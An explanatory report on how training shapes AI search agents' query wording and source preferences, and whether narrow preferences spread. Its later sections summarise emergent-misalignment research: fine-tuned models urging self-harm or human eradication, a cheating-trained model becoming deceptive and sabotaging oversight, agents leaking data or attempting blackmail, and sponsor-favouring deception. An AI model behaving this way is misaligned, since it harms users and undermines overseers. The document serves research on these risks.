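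Trajectories can also carry a retriever's bias into later training. An agent fine-tuned on them learns from queries and page choices that depended on the retriever's results. Developers have begun to train new retrievers on trajectories too, which could create a feedback loop. A biased retriever would influence what an agent reads, and the agent's reading would then provide the labels for the next retriever.

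In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a retriever on an agent's search trajectories. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch on 10,000 questions with four retrievers (BM25 and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding) and kept the 20,893 trajectories with correct answers. A document counted as a positive example for a search if the agent opened it afterwards and a judge model found that it had helped. The negatives were documents the agent had already read and documents in the current results that it never opened.

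With the new retriever, Tongyi DeepResearch answered 49.2% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, compared with 43.7% with an earlier retriever trained on trajectories. Chen and colleagues measured correct answers, the share of evidence found and opened, and the number of tool calls, but not source bias, so their results can't show whether the loop strengthens it.

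Whether it does may depend on where the negatives come from. Suppose half of the documents in a collection are machine-written, but 60% of those the retriever returns are machine-written, and the agent opens documents without regard to who wrote them. Then 60% of the positives will be machine-written. If the negatives come from the whole collection, the formula above adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to the ideal score of a machine-written document and subtracts 0.22 from that of a human-written one. If the negatives come from the same search results as the positives, 60% of them are also machine-written, and both adjustments are zero.

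*ITER* takes its negatives from search results, which may prevent this kind of amplification. It also uses BM25 for some searches, which may help because BM25 tends to favour human-written text. The bias could still grow if the agent preferred to open machine-written pages, or if training on mostly machine-written text were enough to create a preference.

There is evidence of such a loop in recommender systems, which choose items for users without a query. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System* that these systems ranked machine-written text higher, and that feedback strengthened this bias over time and eventually made the recommendations worse.

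### Where the parallel fails

A dense retriever scores text and does not reason about who published it. The passages in these experiments differed in wording, not in publisher. A search agent sees site names and web addresses, knows something about publishers' reputations from pretraining, and can reason in writing about which page to believe. Evidence from retrievers therefore can't show that search training would teach an agent to favour Walmart over Target.

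The parallel between ranking models and agents is closer for preferences that depend on the text itself. When Song and colleagues hid source names and addresses from agents, the agents seemed to keep much of their preference for certain sites. An agent that had learned to favour fluent, specific extracts would tend to choose sites with such text, even without recognising them.

Retrievers and agents also learn from different training signals. Retrievers train on relevance labels that mark which passage should rank higher for each query, so they can easily learn a consistent difference in style. An agent trained with RL usually gets one reward for a whole series of searches, so the link between a page's style and the reward is much noisier.

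An agent can prefer the opposite kind of source from its retriever. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three language models who had written each document and asked them to cite the documents that supported their answers. The authorship information changed attribution quality by 3 to 18%, and the models could favour documents labelled as human-written. A retriever might therefore fill the results with machine-written pages while the agent prefers the few that name a human author.

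## How training changes the queries an agent writes

A biased ranking model changes the order of search results, but the agent's query determines which pages can be ranked. Training that changes how an agent words its queries can therefore favour a source before any results appear. Several studies that tracked agents' queries during search training found clear changes in the number and variety of queries. There is much less evidence on whether training teaches agents to write queries that assume an answer or name a site.

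### One request, three queries

Take the request for a quiet cordless vacuum again, and suppose the agent guesses that an invented brand, Halden, is the quietest. It could word its first query in any of these ways:

| Query | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| quietest cordless stick vacuum decibels | Pages about any brand, from any publisher, can match |
| Halden cordless stick vacuum quiet | Pages that mention Halden rank higher, including its own site |
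| quietest cordless stick vacuum site:walmart.com | Only pages from Walmart's site can appear |

The Halden query favours pages from the manufacturer and shops that stock the brand, even though it doesn't include a publisher's name. It might not return a magazine's test of ten rival models.

The Walmart query uses an operator that restricts a search to one site. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) points out that DuckDuckGo tells users when such a filter is active and Google does not. It quotes a query in which a person limited the results to 15 sites. Someone who reads only an agent's final answer may likewise not learn that the agent searched a single shop.

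### Early rewriting systems

Researchers used RL to train query rewriters years before language models could run searches themselves. In *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Nogueira and Cho (2017) trained a small neural network that ran the user's query, picked useful words from the query and the Wikipedia articles it returned, and searched again with those words. The reward was recall, the share of known relevant documents that appeared in the top 40 results.

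The network was trained separately on three tasks. With the best version, recall rose from 43.6% to 47.9% for finding Wikipedia paragraphs, from 23.4% to 33.7% for finding the article that answers a *Jeopardy!* clue, and from 12.9% to 15.1% for finding the papers that a given paper cites. A network trained with supervised learning came within one to three points of the higher figures, so RL accounts for only part of the gain.

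The training task affected which words the network selected. Given the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the network trained on Wikipedia paragraphs selected words such as "serves" and "accreditation". The one trained on *Jeopardy!* tended to select proper nouns such as "Tunxis", which are more likely to be answers, and the one trained on citations selected "library" and "arts center". This is a single example, but it fits the reward, which teaches the network to select words that retrieve the documents counted as relevant. If most of those documents came from one site, the network could learn that site's typical vocabulary, though Nogueira and Cho didn't test this.

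*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) used RL to train a question rewriter, with a reward based on the answer's F1 score instead of the documents. The rewriter sent questions to a separate question-answering system, which looked for the answer in extracts from Google results. The full system tried 20 rewrites and used another model to pick the best answer, which raised the F1 score from 34.6 to 45.6. Most of this gain came from having 20 attempts, since the same set-up scored 42.9 with the rewriter before RL. The effect of RL is clearer with a single rewrite, where the score rose from 31.0 to 36.8.

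RL also made the questions much stranger. One clue described the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. The system rewrote it as "Who influenced count wrote war?" before RL and "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" afterwards. The average rewrite grew from 6.3 words to 11.9, and 99.8% began with "What is name", an opening that had appeared only nine times before RL. Buck and colleagues suspect the model adopted it because nearly every answer was a name.

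Nothing in the reward specified this phrase, but RL led the rewriter to put it in almost every question. A site name could in principle become common in an agent's queries in the same way if including it tended to earn reward. However, this rewriter was far simpler than a current agent, and the extracts for each question were fixed, so the rewriter's wording could not change which sources the system read.

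Training can teach a language model to write long, repetitive queries. In *DeepRetrieval* (2025), a model that wrote literature-search queries without reasoning beforehand earned reward for long queries early in training. By step 600, it was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times in one query. Models that reasoned before writing avoided this.

### The same agent before and after training

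Training can also raise or lower the number of queries an agent writes. Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model learned to search more often as RL went on. In *REDSearcher* (2026), RL reduced an agent's average number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1 while its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The first began RL without having learned to search, whereas the second had already been through SFT and was making some redundant calls.

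The search engine used in training also affects how often an agent searches. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to search the same copy of Wikipedia with different retrievers. An agent that received random passages soon stopped searching. An agent trained with BM25 wrote more and more queries to make up for poor results, while one trained with the stronger E5 retriever settled on a moderate number.

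Results on whether RL reduces repetition are mixed. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports that after SFT an agent often got stuck, sending the same query or reopening the same page until it ran out of room. RL corrected this by rewarding only the outcome, with no penalty for repetition. But *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of different queries per question fell during training with two existing RL methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, and rose to more than six with the paper's own method, which teaches a model to recognise when its evidence is insufficient. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a fall in the number of different queries can mean either more repetition or fewer searches.

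*KARL* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison, examining one model, GLM 4.5 Air, before RL and after each of two rounds. The reward did not directly encourage variety, but the fully trained agent retrieved 37% more distinct documents than the original model over the first 160 queries on BrowseComp-Plus. On a set of biomedical questions, it retrieved 8% more over the first five queries.

The trained agent was also better at stopping its search once it had the documents it needed. On 87 questions for which every version of the agent found all the necessary documents, accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. In the attempts that still ended in a wrong answer, the agent made fewer searches after finding all the documents, down from 134 to 57.

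Some of this stopping was premature, and such cases became more common. The paper suggests that the agent may have learned a false link between short searches and correct answers. In one case, the agent had already retrieved the sports statistics it needed, but it kept searching for a ready-made total instead of calculating it, then stopped without answering.

These measures are weak evidence about source preference. *KARL* used fixed document collections and counted documents, not publishers, so an agent could retrieve 37% more documents and still draw them all from one site. Comparing one run before training with one run after it would also be unreliable, because an agent's queries vary between attempts. When Zhou and colleagues ran an agent five times on the same BrowseComp questions, the average word overlap between the runs' queries fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16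 in the third.

In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) looked at whether trained query habits carry over to new kinds of question. They recorded the queries of agents trained with Search-R1 and AutoRefine. The agents returned to an earlier query less often on questions from a dataset used in their training than on other questions. The researchers suggest that learned rewriting strategies may generalise poorly. But they had no untrained version of the agents for comparison, so the unfamiliar questions may instead have suited this kind of searching less well.

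### Filtering trajectories by search behaviour

Developers can also influence queries through the trajectories they choose for SFT. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 80,000 trajectories from a large model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking. They scored each trajectory on two measures. The candidate rate is the share of queries that investigate a specific possibility, such as a named person, instead of searching broadly for clues. The switch rate is the number of times the agent changes direction, divided by the number of queries. The combined score was:

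Q = 0.8 × candidate rate + 0.2 × switch rate

The team kept the 10,000 highest-scoring trajectories, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B on the full set and another on the filtered set. On a small version of BrowseComp, the model trained on the filtered set matched or slightly outperformed the other, with an eighth of the data. It also kept more of its mathematical ability, scoring 43.3 on the AIME25 competition problems, compared with 26.7 for the other model.

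The filter may not have caused the improvement. The team did not train a model on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories, and any smaller dataset might do less damage to mathematical ability. The team also measured only the trained models' accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether their queries changed.

The formula may even favour investigating candidates without changing direction, which the team had found usually fails. If an agent writes ten queries, all about the same candidate, its candidate rate is 1 and its switch rate is 0, so it scores 0.8. An agent that writes eight of its ten queries about candidates and changes direction four times scores only 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72. A model trained on trajectories like the first might learn to settle on a candidate early and search mainly for pages about it.

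### Fourteen million search requests

Most other evidence comes from agents in use. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for research agents, from June to December 2025. It grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which contained a single query. For a sample of the longer sessions, a language model labelled how each query differed from the one before. A second model gave the same label in 95% of the cases checked.

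The table covers about 339,000 of these changes. Overlap is the number of documents that two result lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 78% means they share almost nine documents, and 7% means they share one or two.

| Change from the previous query | Share of all changes | Overlap of results | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
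| Narrowing | 21.8% | 22.6% | 78.4% |
| Broadening | 9.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Exploring another aspect | 37.1% | 7.4% | 69.6% |
| Repeating, with little or no change | 32.2% | 78.2% | 20.9% |

Nearly a third of query changes returned mostly documents the agent had already retrieved. Agents rarely broadened a query, and when they did, they narrowed it again at the next step almost half the time. Repetition was most common in fact-finding sessions, where it made up 34% of changes overall and 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that required analysis, it made up 18%.

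An agent that keeps repeating its query is unlikely to find a source that its first results missed. Repetition isn't always a fault, because the agent may be checking something. The logs also don't record whether the agent eventually answered correctly.

Early results may also influence later queries. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents retrieved earlier in the session. This overlap doesn't prove that agents took the words from those documents, because pages on the right topic contain many words the agent might have used anyway. But if one site dominates the first results, its vocabulary could enter the next query and bring up more of its pages. The low figure for repeated queries is partly due to the method, which gives a score of zero when a query has no new words.

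The logs record what agents do, but not which models made the requests or what instructions those models received, so they can't show whether search training taught the agents this behavior.

Consumer chatbots narrow their searches too. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. As a chatbot worked on a single request, its queries became more specific about dates, places and names, and more of their new words came from earlier results.

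The same researchers show that behaviour in use is a poor guide to training, because it also depends on the instructions a model is given. They gave OpenAI models each other's search instructions and tested them on the same 1,000 prompts. o4-mini searched the web on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those written for GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. Even so, most of the difference between the two models remained when they had the same instructions.

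### Queries that assume an answer

When an agent puts a guess into its query, it may find mostly pages that support the guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) treats this as confirmation bias in selecting evidence, which it separates from bias in interpreting evidence. This matches the distinction between consulting sources and trusting them.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested both kinds in ten models. They invented small collections of documents that equally supported a right answer and a wrong one, and asked questions such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In one version, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also said they believed the author was Maren Corvane, which was wrong, and asked the agent to check.

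When the user suggested a wrong answer, documents supporting the right one appeared 55.5 percentage points less often in the search results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the model's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, which was enough to skew the results because the search tool matched keywords. Xiao and Yu could not tell whether the model was looking for confirmation or just copying the user's words, but the agent misses the opposing evidence either way.

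The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Qwen3-Next usually still found the opposing documents but opened them much less often. GLM-5 opened them about as often as before, yet its accuracy fell by 21 points, mainly because of which documents it trusted. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points in GLM-5 and 23 in Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 10.5 in MiniMax M2.5.

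All ten were finished models, so the experiment can't show where these habits came from. An answer-only reward could plausibly encourage them. If a model's first guess on training questions is usually right, putting the guess in a query will quickly turn up support and lead to a correct answer. Training on questions the model can't answer from memory, as in *Iris*, should weaken this incentive. Neither idea appears to have been tested.

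A test would need a way to recognise the habit in a trajectory. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) uses a language model to read an agent's search history and flag it if at least half of the tool calls pursued the same wrong answer. This method would be easy to apply at several checkpoints, but it only works when the right answer is known, and it would also flag an agent that was carefully ruling out a wrong answer.

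### Queries that name a site

The evidence on site names comes from prompt instructions, not training. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), the prompt requires the agent to list the websites to search along with each query. *PatchScout* (2026), which collects web pages on a theme, asks a model for batches of queries. It allows at most two queries per batch to start with the same operator, such as one that restricts results to university sites, evidently to keep the model from relying too heavily on one kind of source.

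No published study appears to have counted the site names in an agent's queries before and after search training. Training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia is unlikely to teach an agent to name sites in its queries, but training on live search could. If queries that include "Reddit" or "Mayo Clinic" lead to correct answers more often, RL will reinforce the name along with the rest of the query. The agent might then name that site even when another source would be better, and in a log that showed only the results, the site would look like the search engine's choice.

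## Whether a narrow source preference spreads to other tasks

Suppose search training has taught an agent to add "Mayo Clinic" to its queries about symptoms. The agent might do the same for symptoms that never came up in training. It might also start to favour large hospitals' websites when looking for diet advice, or defer more to institutions in tasks that involve no searching. Evidence that a preference spreads in one of these ways is only weak evidence that it spreads in the others.

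### Three degrees of spread

Within-domain spread occurs when a preference carries over from the training examples to new examples of the same kind. Song and colleagues demonstrated it with models that favoured an invented shop on requests absent from the training data.

In cross-domain spread, a narrow source preference carries over to other subjects or other sources. *Whose Facts Win?* comes close to showing this, but its model carried over a habit of discounting copies to unfamiliar types of source, not a preference for a particular source. Evidence from retrievers is mixed, because after training on MS MARCO, the same model could favour machine-written text on one collection and human-written text on another.

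At its widest, the spread would reach broader traits, so that training on source choices changed a model's deference, politics or honesty. None of the experiments on source preference tested for this. The nearest evidence comes from models trained on other narrow tasks, usually giving bad advice or writing insecure code.

### From medical advice to DIY advice

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how much behavior trained in one field spread to others in five models. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers in other fields, such as cooking and DIY. They did the same for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), training on legal or medical questions.

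The rate in the trained field predicted the rate in each other field through a simple formula:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β is how steeply the behaviour in the other field rises with the behaviour in the trained one. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to 54%.

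For each pair of fields, a single line fitted all five models well. Sycophancy rates in new fields were close to those in the trained one. Common ways to restrain training, such as penalising large weights, mostly weakened the behaviour in the trained and new fields alike. Updating only a model's last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice at the same level of learning, but made little difference to sycophancy.

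If source preferences followed a similar line, a developer could measure one in shopping and predict its strength in hotel searches. But a preference for a particular shop usually can't carry over, because most shops don't list hotels. The agent would need a more general preference, such as one for large companies.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment, and it did not occur when they trained the model on secure code instead.

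*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase bad behaviour on subjects outside the training domain, and the increase must not come from a loss of ability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify if it gives bad advice only about medicine.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, then tested it on 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct answers did not. They also describe a separate experiment in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters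 gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

RL can produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. The result is relevant to search agents because o3-mini had no examples of bad behaviour to copy and learned only from a score, as in most search training.

The effect appears only when enough of the training data is incorrect. Bad health advice caused it at 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%. Further training on correct data easily reversed it. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, only 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5%.

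Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A general test could therefore miss the narrower effects of training an agent to favour a source.

### Why bad code might make a model malicious

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of character a model learns about during pretraining, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. When training rewards wrong answers, strengthening one of these characters makes those answers more likely, but it also affects other behaviour.

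To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active, and that reactivating some of them improves the model's behaviour.

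Other researchers emphasise the intention that the training data implies, or properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues say nobody can yet choose between these explanations, because the evidence for each comes from different models and datasets.

The robustness of the effect is also in doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

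The measurements are often crude too. Many studies use fewer than ten questions, and their results depend on which model judges the answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models trained on matched harmless data showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, which supports the basic finding. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in different ways.

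### The goblins in ChatGPT

Training data doesn't have to be harmful to have odd effects on other tasks. Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which models became misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, scatological answers, or facts that are each innocuous but together imply a persona.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward used to train the "Nerdy" personality offered in ChatGPT happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins received a higher reward on average than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present.

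The habit still spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. During training, mentions of these creatures increased by almost the same proportion with and without the instructions, though from very different starting rates. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Later fine-tuning used some of the model's own outputs as data, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

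If search training happened to reward including a site's name in queries, the name could appear in other tasks as the goblin mentions did, but it would also change which sources the agent reads.

### Training on an agent's tool calls

Two studies come closer to search agents, although neither trained a source preference. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on sets of about 1,000 synthetic trajectories. In each trajectory, an agent used a series of tools to do an ordinary job, such as analysing students' test results. In the harmful set, the agent also took harmful actions, such as shutting down another program to free up resources.

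Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote the trajectories, make a second set by removing the harmful steps. A third set was harmless from the start. Dixit also trained a model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, to check the effect of tool-use training in general.

The tests gave each model an opportunity to leak confidential information or commit blackmail. Dixit ran each scenario 1,000 times.

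| Training data | Leaked information | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Harmful trajectories | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| The same trajectories without the harmful steps | 24.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmless trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 0.3% or less |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 0.3% or less |
| ToolACE | 7.3% | 0.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference to leaking. Dixit concludes that prompting a model to write harmful trajectories affects the whole trajectory, not just the harmful steps. But the filter had instructions to leave each system message unchanged, and that message listed all the agent's tools, including those for checking on resources and conflicts. The filtered set therefore probably still differed visibly from the set that was harmless from the start, which may be a more ordinary explanation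 for the continued leaking.

The models became worse in only some ways. All of them scored 0% on tests of scheming, such as undermining oversight or copying themselves elsewhere, and on a test of pretending to be aligned. Each test had only 100 runs, so it could have missed a true rate of up to about 3%. The fine-tuned models all got worse by similar amounts on broad safety benchmarks, even though they leaked at very different rates.

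The result most relevant to source preference is that agents trained on Gemini and Claude trajectories leaked information at different rates, even though both sets of trajectories were harmless and covered the same tasks. This adds to the earlier concern that a student could pick up a teacher's preferred sites from trajectories filtered only for correct answers. But Dixit tested one student model with a single prompt per scenario, used no RL, and left out the reasoning that real agents write between tool calls.

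### Training on stereotypes about faces

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that reads both images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired a photograph of a face with a question and a racist answer. They tested it on 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text questions on general subjects.

A judge model scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were, and the researchers kept the worst score. These scores averaged 70.7 on the photographs and 41.2 on the text questions. The original model averaged 1.4 on the photographs. The scores measure severity, so 70.7 does not mean that 71% of answers were harmful.

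The damage depended on how much of the model the training could change. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and varied its rank, which sets the number of those weights. At the lowest rank, the score was 39.1 on the photographs but 1.2 on the text questions, so a developer who tested that model with text alone would have concluded that it was unharmed.

The researchers also report that a training set with only 10% harmful data produced a score of 39.1. The lowest-rank model trained entirely on harmful data has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two results may be a mistake. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment more than adjusting the model's internal activity did, but neither removed it.

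Despite the paper's title, these tests measured answers to questions, not tool use. Some of the spread may also be narrower than it looks. Everyday photographs often show people, and the misaligned answers included stereotypes, so the model was partly repeating what it had learned about faces. The main lesson for search agents is that testing one by asking about sources in ordinary chat might not reveal a source preference it learned from result lists.

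### What could keep a preference in its place

Models show some learned behaviours mainly under the conditions in which they learned them. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, if a model mentioned goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 30% under the others, its narrowness would be 60 percentage points.

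Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Behaviour tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activity further from its default state. The correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also reduced the distance directly by training a model to respond to a playful prompt as it would by default. Sycophancy that the model then learned under the playful prompt spread much more widely, with a narrowness of 5.6 points instead of 26.

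Search training typically repeats the same instructions and tool descriptions in every example. If these put a model in a state far from its default, a source preference learned during that training might not spread to tasks other than search. The experiments didn't include search agents, so it's unclear how far such instructions move a model from its default state.

Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. When the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained the same habit under another prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Similarly, if a model already mildly prefers Amazon in ordinary chat, that might help a preference learned in search to spread.

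Developers can also limit the spread on purpose. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during RL that preserved a reference persona. The penalty cut cheating on programming tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. A similar penalty might confine a source preference to search, although that would not help users of the search agent.

### What a model might infer from a favourite shop

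The main reason to expect a narrow preference to spread is that a model may learn a general trait that explains its narrow training data. If one shop usually has the better product in that data, the simplest explanation is that this shop is good. A model that learned only this would prefer only that shop. But it might learn that well-known shops are good, and favour other large retailers too. It might also learn to rely more on source names and less on descriptions, which would strengthen its existing preferences in every domain.

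None of these explanations requires a malicious character. An agent that picks the better product is serving its user, and the models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers stayed aligned. Ordinary search training therefore seems unlikely to make an agent dishonest just by giving it a preference for one shop. Dishonesty is a more plausible result if a developer trains an agent to recommend a sponsor's worse products as the best available, because that trains it to deceive its user.

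### An experiment to test it directly

None of these studies trained an agent to favour one source and then tested it on unrelated tasks. A researcher could do this with an offline collection of product pages and two invented shops, Orvane and Teldry. Six copies of one search agent would run the same searches and receive the same pages, with only the shop names and the rewards differing between copies.

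| Copy of the agent | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Shows existing preferences and traits |
| Balanced | Rewarded for the better product, with each shop having it half the time | Shows the effect of further training by itself |
| Favoured | The same reward, with Orvane having the better product 80% of the time | Creates the preference |
| Reversed | The same reward, with Orvane having it 20% of the time | Creates the opposite preference |
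| Sponsored | Rewarded for choosing Orvane, even when its product is worse | Combines a preference with harm to the user |
| Unhelpful | Rewarded for the worse product, with each shop having it half the time | Shows the effect of harm without a preference |

The researcher would first confirm the preference on new shopping requests, using equally good products and swapping the shop names and the order. To measure whether the preference spreads to other domains, the researcher would put the same two names on hotel listings and news articles. The researcher would also have the agent choose between real shops, to check whether it had come to favour large retailers or to rely more on names in general. Repeating some tests in ordinary chat, without the search instructions, would show whether the preference depends on those instructions.

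Tests for broader traits could measure whether the agent accepts a user's wrong suggestion, favours political outlets by name, or gives a false reason for its choice. General misalignment questions would allow comparison with earlier work. The researcher should also measure accuracy and coherence, since a damaged model can look misaligned.

The comparison between the favoured and reversed copies matters most. Suppose that in shopping, the favoured copy chooses Orvane's products 75% of the time and the reversed copy 25%, and that they choose its hotels 58% and 42% of the time. The gap is 50 points in shopping and 16 in hotels, so about a third of the preference has spread. If both copies become more sycophantic by the same amount as the balanced one, the further training caused the change, not the preference. If only the sponsored and unhelpful copies become dishonest, the harm to users is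 the cause.

The tests would have to be large. The researcher would need roughly 1,600 independent choices per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level, between two copies that each choose Orvane about half the time. Detecting a rise in lying from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 responses per copy, far more than the 100 runs in Dixit's scheming tests. The researcher would also need to repeat the training several times, with Teldry as the favoured shop in half of the repeats, because a single training run can produce quirks unrelated to the preference.

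## What the citations of deployed AI search systems show

Outside researchers can record which pages ChatGPT cites, even though they can't retrain it. Studies of commercial systems cover far more questions and sites than any training experiment, but it is harder to isolate the effect of training in them, because each citation depends on the model, its instructions, its search engine and what was on the web that day. Citations also don't show everything an agent consulted, since these systems usually find many more pages than they cite.

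### Four large comparisons

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses data from a website where people compare two AI answers to their own question. The data include 24,069 conversations from between March and May 2025, in which 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave 366,087 citations. About 9% of the citations linked to news outlets, and the paper's main results cover only these citations.

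*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most queries were terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or related questions that Google suggested. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) asked three models for the latest articles on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025, and compared the answers with Google News. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, gave Google and four AI systems 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services.

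| Study | Concentration | Overlap with ordinary search | Source quality | Political lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Top 20 outlets received 67% of OpenAI's news citations, 32% of Google's and 29% of Perplexity's | No comparison | 90–96% from high-quality outlets | 15–26% from left-leaning outlets, at most 1.2% from right-leaning ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | Slightly lower than Google and Bing | 38% of domains appeared in both kinds of engine, 37% only in AI engines | No better than Google and Bing | Left of centre, like Google and Bing |
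| Minici and colleagues | 11–15 outlets per topic, against 20 on Google News | No overall figure | Depends on the rating used | Two models to the right of Google News, one slightly to the left |
| Chen and colleagues | No overall figure | 4–15%, averaged over queries | No rating | No measure |

Chen and colleagues' overlap figures are low partly because of their formula, which is the same one Ning and colleagues used in their study of search logs. It gives two lists of ten that share two domains a score of only 11%. Gemini, which used Google Search to find its pages, also averaged 11%. Systems that rewrite a question before searching will get different results from the same search engine, so a low overlap doesn't by itself indicate a source preference.

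The 37% figure in Zhang and colleagues' study comes from comparing six AI engines with only the first page of Google and Bing results, so a site on Google's second page would count as unique to AI. When an AI engine and a search engine returned the same domain, it was most often the search engine's top result.

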